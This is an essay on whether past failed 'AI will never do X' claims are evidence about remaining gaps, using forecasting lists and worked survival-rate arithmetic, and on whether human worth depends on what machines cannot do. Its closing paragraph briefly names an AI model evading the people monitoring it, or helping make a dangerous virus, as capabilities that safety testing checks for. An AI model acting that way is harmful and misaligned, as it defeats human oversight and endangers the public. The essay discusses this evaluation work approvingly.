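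In *The God of the Gaps, Natural Theology, and Intelligent Design*, Kojonen (2016) thinks there are strong grounds for expecting scientists to solve a problem that closely resembles ones they have already solved, and much weaker grounds if it is very different. By this standard, AI will almost certainly master the next board game, because it would be much like chess and Go. There is less reason to expect AI to persuade two feuding brothers to share a farm, because that task is not much like either game.

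The conclusion is also true only if machines eventually match every remaining ability, which can be much less likely than matching any given one. If ten abilities remained and machines had an independent 90% chance of eventually matching each, they would have only a 35% chance of matching all ten.

Fox makes two exceptions. He is confident that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute a function that Turing's mathematical model of a computer can't. Unless Penrose was right about the brain, people have the same limits, so these aren't gaps between people and machines.

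### Claims that can fail but never succeed

A claim that no machine will ever do something can be refuted but never confirmed, because a later machine might still do it. Suppose people make 100 such claims, of which 90 are true. After a few centuries machines may have refuted the other ten, and anyone who counts only the settled claims will find that all of them were false. The fact that every settled claim was false is therefore no evidence about the open ones.

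A similar problem comes up in the debate about God. The atheist writer Jeffery Jay Lowder argues that natural explanations have often replaced supernatural ones, never the reverse, and that this pattern is more likely if nothing supernatural exists. He reasons that if nothing supernatural exists, every true scientific explanation must be natural (Secular Frontier, *The Evidential Argument from the History of Science, Part 2*). McIntosh (2023), in *Is the History of Science Evidence for Naturalism?*, accepts the history but replies that scientists allow only natural explanations as a matter of method. If so, the history would look much the same whether or not God exists, and it favours neither side.

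McIntosh's reply seems only partly right. A rule of method can guarantee that scientists propose natural explanations, but not that those explanations predict eclipses or help cure infections. Likewise, a claim that AI will "never" do something can only be settled by being refuted, but logic doesn't guarantee that many such claims will be refuted or that this will happen within decades. The number and speed of the refutations are therefore evidence about AI.

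### Lists made in advance

Collections of old claims favour the famous failures, so it is better to use lists that somebody fixed beforehand.

A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when 32 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done ten of them by February 2023, compared with the about nine implied by the researchers' forecasts. That count is now badly out of date. GPT-4 came out the following month, and *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that Levermore chose not to rescore the list for it. The researchers' median date for AI to generate and prove top theorems was 2066, but AI can already at least prove such theorems.

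Ajeya Cotra made a more recent list in January 2026, with five tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five harder ones that she thought it probably wouldn't. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of mid-August. Among the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It had not clearly organised a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed only a publishable mathematics paper, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

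Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A list made in advance isn't influenced by hindsight, but its tasks can still be unrepresentative.

In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a sceptic's list of predictions, mostly about things he said would not happen before a certain year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) already counts two of his predictions for 2028 as correct. They concern robots that help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and robots that carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He sees no real progress on either in eight years. A history that covers only failed predictions would leave out both.

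These lists also suggest that the claims do not form a single class to generalise from. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Someone who predicts that robots will soon fold laundry as well as people can cite a high success rate by grouping the task with others that people thought were hard for AI, or a low one by grouping it with housework.

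The list of claims can also grow without end. A sceptic can add running a restaurant kitchen and then running one during a power cut, while an enthusiast can split chess into a hundred openings and count each as a victory. The premise that machines have matched "most" of the abilities means very little unless both sides agree on how to count them.

### A worked example

Suppose that someone collects 23 claims that people made 20 years ago, and finds that machines have refuted 12 of them. The 11 survivors have each been open for 20 years, and the other 12 lasted 80 years between them, for a total of 300 claim-years. All these numbers are invented. They give a rate of 12/300, or 4% a year. If every open claim is equally likely to fail and the rate stays the same, the chance that a claim survives another t years is

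S = e^(−0.04t).

Machines have refuted more than half of the claims, but each remaining claim still has about a 67% chance of surviving another ten years. Twelve refutations are too few to estimate the refutation rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7% a year, which gives a ten-year chance of survival between 50% and 81%.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

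| Assumption about the open claims | Chance that one survives ten years |
|---|---|
| They fail at 4% a year | 67% |
| They are harder, and fail at 2% a year | 82% |
| Most of them are true | 89% |
| They fail at 4% a year now, and the rate doubles every five years | 42% |
| They fail at 2% a year now, and the rate doubles every five years | 65% |

The 89% comes from assuming that nine of the original claims were true and 14 were false, and that machines refuted 10% of the remaining false claims each year. After 20 years, machines would have refuted about 12 of the 14 false claims and none of the true ones, which gives the same record. But nine of the 11 remaining gaps would be permanent, however quickly AI improved.

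The timing of the refutations could help distinguish these cases. We would expect about nine refutations in the first ten years and three in the next ten if most of the remaining claims were true, compared with about eight and five at a steady 4%. With so few claims, that difference could easily be due to chance.

If the surviving claims are harder but progress is accelerating, the two corrections can almost cancel out, as the last row shows. Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the speed of progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, predicted a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading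 AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

Levermore's count gives a rough estimate. If the ten successes were spread evenly over six and a half years, open tasks closed at a rate of 5.7% a year, and a task that was still open had a 57% chance of staying open for another ten years. That chance is probably too high for the writing and mathematics tasks on the list, given what has happened since, and may be too low for some of the physical ones.

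### The reverse charge

Sceptics have their own version of the "God of the gaps" charge. They say that believers in AI respond to every current failure by promising that future systems will succeed.

In *The New Promissory Materialism*, the philosopher Karl Popper criticises people who admit that they can't yet explain the mind in physical terms but promise that brain research eventually will. He calls this promise "a cheque drawn against his future prospects". Popper accepts that it might come true, but objects that the materialists haven't based it on any survey of brain research. They also defend it by saying that later theories can always overturn today's evidence, and he points out that this would be an equally good reason to doubt that cats and elephants exist.

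In Mind Matters' *Big Data Can Lie* (2019), Robert J. Marks calls the AI version of the "God of the gaps" argument an "algorithm-of-the-gaps". His example is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when someone combines the data. He compares two baseball players, Babe and Mickey. Babe got 8 hits in 10 attempts in April and 27 in 90 in May, while Mickey got 45 in 90 and then 2 in 10. Babe has the better batting average in each month, but Mickey has the better average overall, with 47 hits to Babe's 35 in 100 attempts each. Marks thought that only experienced people could notice such problems and question the results. He said "Don't hold your breath" to anyone who expected programmers to write code that could do it one day.

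Language models can now find Simpson's paradox in a table and explain it, so that promise came true within a few years, but others didn't. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and that Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. Neither happened. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution about nine months after McLau's deadline, so his forecast would have been correct if it had not specified a date or a particular model.

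In *Promissory Metaphysics*, Lane defends materialists against a charge like Popper's. He says their science has produced astounding results with tools still in their infancy, so it is too early to give up on it. That is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't show what the research will find.

Promises about AI that rest on measurements of the task in question are better than the ones Popper criticised. METR's results are a decent basis for predicting that models will complete longer software tasks next year, but not for predicting that a robot will be able to bathe an elderly person.

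Both sides also tend to use history selectively. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that people shouldn't dismiss AI's risks by calling something impossible, because much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. But they also call the past an unreliable guide when sceptics use it to argue that AI isn't dangerous. If it is unreliable, the many failed claims of impossibility are also weaker evidence that the remaining gaps will close.

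### What would count against each side?

Both charges are about a habit of protecting a belief from evidence, and a person can have either habit and still be right.

| | "This gap won't close" | "This gap will close" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against it | A machine does the task under conditions that the sceptic agreed beforehand | Years of serious, well-funded work bring little progress |
| How people avoid the evidence | They say that the task was never a real test | They say that the next system will do it |

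Brooks puts awkward cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". One is his 2018 prediction that no major American city would have driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks replies that people had promised cars that drive themselves, while Waymo has remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. He still wants credit for accuracy in cases like this. But he does count Waymo's cars as driverless when judging another of his predictions, that no such service would reach 50 big American cities before 2028. He still expects to be right about that.

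Landgrebe and Smith's view is harder to falsify. They predict that machines will fail tests with constantly new material, but they are also confident that developers will end up optimising for any test of reliability in changing conditions. If a machine passed such a test, they could say that developers had optimised for it.

It is harder to say when someone who expects a gap to close should give up that belief. Kojonen discusses the philosopher Del Ratzsch's suggestion that if ten thousand years of research had only made natural explanations of the origin of life look worse, this would be evidence about what nature can do. Few people would wait that long for a robot to close a gap, but Kojonen also mentions a more practical test. Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there only if a proper search would have found it. If someone looks in a bathroom and doesn't see a Great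 Dane, there almost certainly isn't one there, because a dog that size would be hard to miss.

By this test, the lack of robots that care for elderly people is weak evidence that such robots are impossible. Brooks himself says that nobody has funded the basic research needed to build them. The lack of AI wedding planners is better evidence about what AI could do in August 2026, because companies had a clear incentive to build them, as Cotra pointed out.

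The bet between Marcus and Brundage is a good model because either man can lose. Their judges may also count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided the cost would be modest. But the bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a win for Brundage would not show whether AI can do them.

### Where the comparison with theology fails

Scientists close a gap by explaining something, so a biologist has to find out how the bacterial flagellum actually evolved. Engineers close a gap in AI capabilities by building a machine that can do the task, and they can use any method that works. A machine that writes a good poem also doesn't make the poet's ability any less real, whereas Laplace's explanation of the planets' stability left nothing for God to do in keeping them stable.

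Once someone names a task that AI can't do, a company can also train a model for it, whereas Laplace couldn't adjust the planets to make their orbits easier to explain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that many laboratories optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise the score. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a famous gap closes because of this targeted effort, its closing is weaker evidence that the other gaps will close.

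Engineers can also change the task, for example by mapping the streets in advance or paying someone to shut a car door that a passenger left open, as Brooks says Waymo does. People can also improve, whereas the solar system didn't become more complicated as Laplace worked to explain it.

### Who has to prove what?

Past closures do show that "no machine can do this now" and "I can't imagine how a machine would do it" are bad reasons to conclude that no machine ever will. Capable people have relied on both and been proved wrong, often within a few decades. Anyone who claims that machines will never do a task therefore needs a reason specific to that task, such as a theorem or a law of physics.

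Past closures don't show that the remaining gaps will close soon. Optimists also have a long record of missed dates, so anyone who predicts that robots will care for elderly people by 2032 needs evidence about those robots, such as a prototype that works repeatedly in ordinary homes. It isn't enough that skeptics were wrong about chess. Someone who says only that they don't know whether a gap will close doesn't need such evidence.

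## Should human worth rest on what machines cannot do?

Nobody knows how many of the remaining gaps will close. L. M. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, thinks people don't need to know this to understand what a human being is. In the passage Walbert quotes, he rejects the "human of the gaps", the attempt to define humanity by what machines can't yet do.

A reader could take that passage as a warning that the gaps will close, but Sacasas also makes an argument that would hold even if they never did. In his newsletter essay *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026), he points out that aircraft fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, a bird of prey. The kite is no worse off and has no reason to stop flying, because it never flew to show it was unique. Sacasas grants, for the sake of argument, that language models can think, and says people should keep thinking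 anyway because it brings them joy.

Suppose a laboratory finished training a model last Tuesday that writes better poetry than anyone alive, and hasn't told anybody. It would be very strange to say that every poet's worth fell on Tuesday, or that it would rise again if a fire destroyed the model. If poets' worth didn't change on Tuesday, then it didn't depend on their being better than machines, even when they were.

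Sacasas looks for what is human in ordinary thinking, talking and judging, including whatever machines can also do, much as Bonhoeffer wanted to speak of God at the centre of life rather than at its boundaries. But Bonhoeffer already had a detailed account of who God is. Sacasas gives no such account of people in the essay, though he admits in a footnote that asking what makes them happy requires one.

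One reader of the essay called it "oddly defeatist" and argued that people are irreplaceable because of their bodies, experience and taste. That may be true, but it adds to the list of things machines lack, which is the habit Sacasas was criticising.

### When being first is the point

The kite example fits activities like singing in the shower, but some human activities are more competitive. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recalls growing up feeling that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. His heroes were polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, too late to discover it.

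A mathematician who spent twenty years trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis has been in Scott's position since November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude proved it. She can still enjoy the subject and is no less a person than before, but she has lost the chance to be the first to prove the hypothesis. A translator who likes her work partly because readers need it faces a similar loss. Sacasas's argument shows that neither woman has lost any worth, but their losses are still real, and telling them to carry on for the joy of it could sound glib.

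### Did worth ever depend on ability?

Machines outperforming people may not threaten human worth at all. Chess grandmasters don't have more rights than people who can't play, and a newborn baby, who can do almost nothing, matters as much as a surgeon. If being worse than another person at everything doesn't make someone worth less, it is hard to see why being worse than a machine would.

But people haven't always believed this. Men long justified denying women the vote partly by claiming that women reasoned less well. Many people still appeal to ability when they compare humans with other animals. If asked why it is acceptable to kill a pig for food but not a baby, they may mention reason or language, although a baby has little of either. Anyone who gives this answer faces a problem if a machine turns out to reason better than they do.

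In *A blooming tree*, Schneider advises people not to rest human value on superiority, which he says "usually turns out to be illusory, or transient at best". He draws a comparison with English readers who had learned a particular version of creationism from popular books, many of whom lost their faith when Darwin explained nature's glory differently. People who had never relied on those books lost their faith much less often.

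Others look for a better foundation in religion. Tyler Austin Harper's Atlantic essay *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026) takes up the term "remainder humanism", which Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, uses for defining the human as whatever technology has not yet taken over. Robin Manley, who interviewed Weatherby, says Weatherby's book identifies this mistake in all the prevailing frameworks for AI research, including the arguments of sceptics such as Noam Chomsky. Harper's alternative is the Christian idea that people are special because God made them in his image, which would be true whatever robots could do. He thinks secular humanism may not be able to defend human dignity unless it finds an equally deep argument.

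The obvious objection is that this answer persuades only people who believe in God. A common secular answer is that people matter because their lives can go well or badly for them. That is true of newborns and surgeons alike, and it stays true however capable machines become. If some machines turned out to be conscious, they might matter too, but people wouldn't matter any less. The secular answer probably wouldn't satisfy Harper, because it also applies to pigs and so doesn't make humans special.

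### Minds with different limits

The psychologist Tom Griffiths doubts that it makes sense to rank human and machine minds on a single scale. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that three limits shaped the human mind:

- **Time.** A person has one lifetime to learn in, so people have to learn from few examples.
- **Computation.** A person has one brain, which can't grow to fit a harder problem, so people have to break problems into parts and choose what to think about.
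- **Communication.** People can't copy what they know directly into another brain, so they need language, teaching and culture that builds up over generations.

Machines don't have these limits to the same extent. A program can practise Go for many human lifetimes, developers can give it more processors, and copying everything it has learned takes minutes. The Chinese essayist 小兔子斯嘉丽 (2026) gives an example of the human limit on communication in *提问、品味、创造力…所谓人类“护城河”正在按月过期* ("Asking questions, taste, creativity… humanity's so-called 'moats' are expiring by the month"). An editor who has developed her taste over 40 years can't pass on her neural connections to a 22-year-old when she retires, so the young editor has to read, make mistakes and get told off, as she did.

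Griffiths explains why human and machine abilities differ so much, and why a machine that beats people at one task may fail at another that seems easier. But his theory doesn't rule out a machine that is better at everything. As long as each side leads on some tasks, the overall winner depends on how much weight each task gets, and people can reasonably refuse to pick one. A machine that led on every task would win whatever the weights. The theory also doesn't explain why human minds matter. Griffiths was trying to explain human intelligence, so this is a problem only for people who use his theory to defend human worth.

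### Choices that nobody can rerun

In a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what would be special about people if AI could do almost any task as well as they can. He had noticed that he never wanted to frame a picture he had made with AI, however good it was, because he could always refresh the page and get a thousand others about as good. He said AI "never really 'commits' to anything", because its users can rewind it and run it again.

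An AI can be rerun to produce many versions of a work, but a person can't. A novelist publishes one book and not the others she might have written, and by the time she writes another she has changed. Scott Aaronson argued that the choices Shakespeare and the Beatles made changed the standards people use to judge plays and songs. In his view, an AI might suggest a thousand new directions for music, but people would have little reason to follow any one of them unless a person had chosen it. He concluded that human frailty and mortality would remain the main source of human specialness after the other sources had gone.

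Aaronson then considered whether technology might one day copy people too. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. This would rule out copying a person if identity depends on the exact state of the molecules in the brain, but not if it depends only on which neurons connect and fire, because that is ordinary information, which can be copied. Aaronson doesn't claim to know which is right, and nobody else knows either.

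The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, found it odd to connect human specialness with being impossible to copy or predict. It does seem odd in some cases. If someone invented a brain copier tomorrow, a promise a couple made yesterday would mean as much as before. A commenter on the 2024 talk objected that this view would give bacteria and quantum computers the same value as people. Aaronson's proposal applied only to creative and intelligent beings, which excludes bacteria but might include an intelligent quantum computer.

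Ordinary machines could also qualify. A company could let a model write one novel and then destroy every copy of the model. Aaronson mentions Geoffrey Hinton's idea of running powerful AI only on noisy analogue hardware, so that it couldn't easily copy itself. Such an AI would have much of the specialness that Aaronson attributes to people. His criterion is therefore another gap that engineers could choose to close. He seems to have seen this danger, since he wrote in *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)* (2022) that people would "strategically redefine" their limits as their last strengths.

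His argument works better as an explanation of why people care where art comes from. 小兔子斯嘉丽 describes experiments from 2026 in which people enjoyed AI art about as much as human art but would pay less for it, mainly because they thought less work had gone into it. They valued it more after hearing that a person had spent time choosing and adjusting. This suggests that effort matters to buyers, whether or not anybody could rerun the artist.

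### A fourth displacement?

Some writers think people should accept the loss of their special position. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include Hinton, describe AI as the fourth "decentering" in human history. Copernicus moved people from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the top of the living world, and Freud removed the conscious self from control of the mind. AI now challenges the belief that humans are at the top in intelligence. They add that people meet this change every day in predictive text and automatic translation, whereas the earlier ones took study to absorb. They claim only that AI performs strongly on tasks under specified conditions, not that it has broad "cognitive superiority".

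The comparison with Copernicus is imperfect. He corrected a mistake, since the Earth had never been at the centre of the universe. But anyone who said in 1990 that people were better than any machine at mathematics was right, and that changed recently because people built AI.

The implications for human worth are also unclear. People still mattered after they learned that the Earth goes round the Sun, which suggests that their worth never depended on the Earth's position. The history of displacement therefore fits Sacasas's view at least as well as it fits the view that people are becoming less important.

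In *The AI Delusion*, Miah suggests that people insist they are irreplaceable partly out of psychological need. The experiments on how people react to news about AI give this some support. But people can need to believe something that is also true, so the motive doesn't show that any particular claim about machines is wrong. Miah hopes that giving up the idea that humans are central will lead people to value animals and the environment more. It might, but people could also conclude that the most capable machines deserve the special status humans used to claim.

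### Keeping roles for people by choice

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was horrified when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. According to Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, he spent his later career arguing that people shouldn't use computers for some tasks even if computers can do them. This position doesn't depend on a gap between human and AI capabilities, because someone can think that a machine would be an excellent judge and still want judges to be human.

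小兔子斯嘉丽 explains that doctors, judges and professors have authority partly because they know more than other people. If machines came to know more than all of them, "because we are human" could still be a reason to leave decisions to people, but it would be a political principle and not a claim about ability. For example, a person could say "this is still my life" while telling a machine that its judgement is probably better.

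People can clearly keep the right to make decisions about their own lives even if machines would decide better. A competent adult can usually refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right that it would help. Voters can choose a government that most economists think will make them poorer.

The right is much harder to defend when the mistakes harm somebody else. Suppose a machine reaches the correct verdict in 95 trials out of 100 and a human judge in 85, and that they disagree in 16. The machine must then be right in 13 of those disagreements and the judge in three. If the judge always has the final say and never defers, the court gets 15 verdicts wrong instead of five, and defendants and victims suffer for the extra errors. The judge can improve on the machine only by knowing when to overrule it. If the judge overruled it in only the three cases where the judge was right, the court would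 get 98 verdicts right.

There are other reasons to keep human judges. A defendant may want to hear the verdict from someone who can be ashamed of getting it wrong, and citizens can remove a human judge from office. It would also be dangerous to hand every court over to AI based on a test that might be faulty. These reasons are serious, but people who rely on them should say how many wrong verdicts they would accept to keep human judges.

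Reserving a job for a person also achieves little if the person has to behave like a machine. In The Convivial Society's *Render Unto the Machine*, Sacasas describes two hours of calls to a credit card company. He dealt with an automated system, people who kept to their instructions, and finally someone who changed the whole experience by taking responsibility for his problem. A rule requiring companies to employ human agents would also have protected the people reading from a script. Sacasas says society needs an account of what is good for people to do, whether or not a machine does it better.

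### Why the comparison still matters

Wages often depend on what machines can't do, even if dignity doesn't. A translator's income depends on what else her customers can buy, whatever her worth as a person. Theopolis Institute's *Becoming What We Make* agrees that outperforming other creatures doesn't determine human worth, but points out that AI companies deliberately build products that imitate people and measure their success by comparison with people. Workers can't ignore this comparison, even though it is a bad guide to their value. Someone choosing between training as a plumber and as a translator needs to know how quickly the gap between human and AI capabilities is closing in each job.

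Schools also need to compare human and AI abilities, but the comparison can't settle what they should teach. Some of Aaronson's colleagues asked why students should have to learn things that AI can do just as well. He replied that schools still teach spelling and arithmetic because nobody has found a way to teach higher-level ideas without them. The philosopher Sasha Mudd gave a different reason in Prospect in 2024. She said people value learning apart from anything it produces, because it teaches them to tolerate frustration, examine their prejudices and think for themselves.

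Mudd also argues that machines only describe and predict, whereas people explain. This claim relies on a gap between human and machine abilities, and it looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Her point about learning doesn't depend on that gap. A child who works out a proof has learned patience even if a machine could have written the proof in a second. But schools can't use this point to decide which subjects to keep, because learning to use logarithm tables also required patience, and few people want schools to teach them again.

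Safety decisions depend on knowing what machines can't do. A company deciding whether to release a model has to find out whether it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and a government may need to know whether it could evade the people monitoring it. Aaronson says that human specialness would be no defence against an AI that didn't care about it. Anyone whose self-respect depends on machines failing these tests has a reason to underestimate the machines, and so is poorly suited to assessing their safety.
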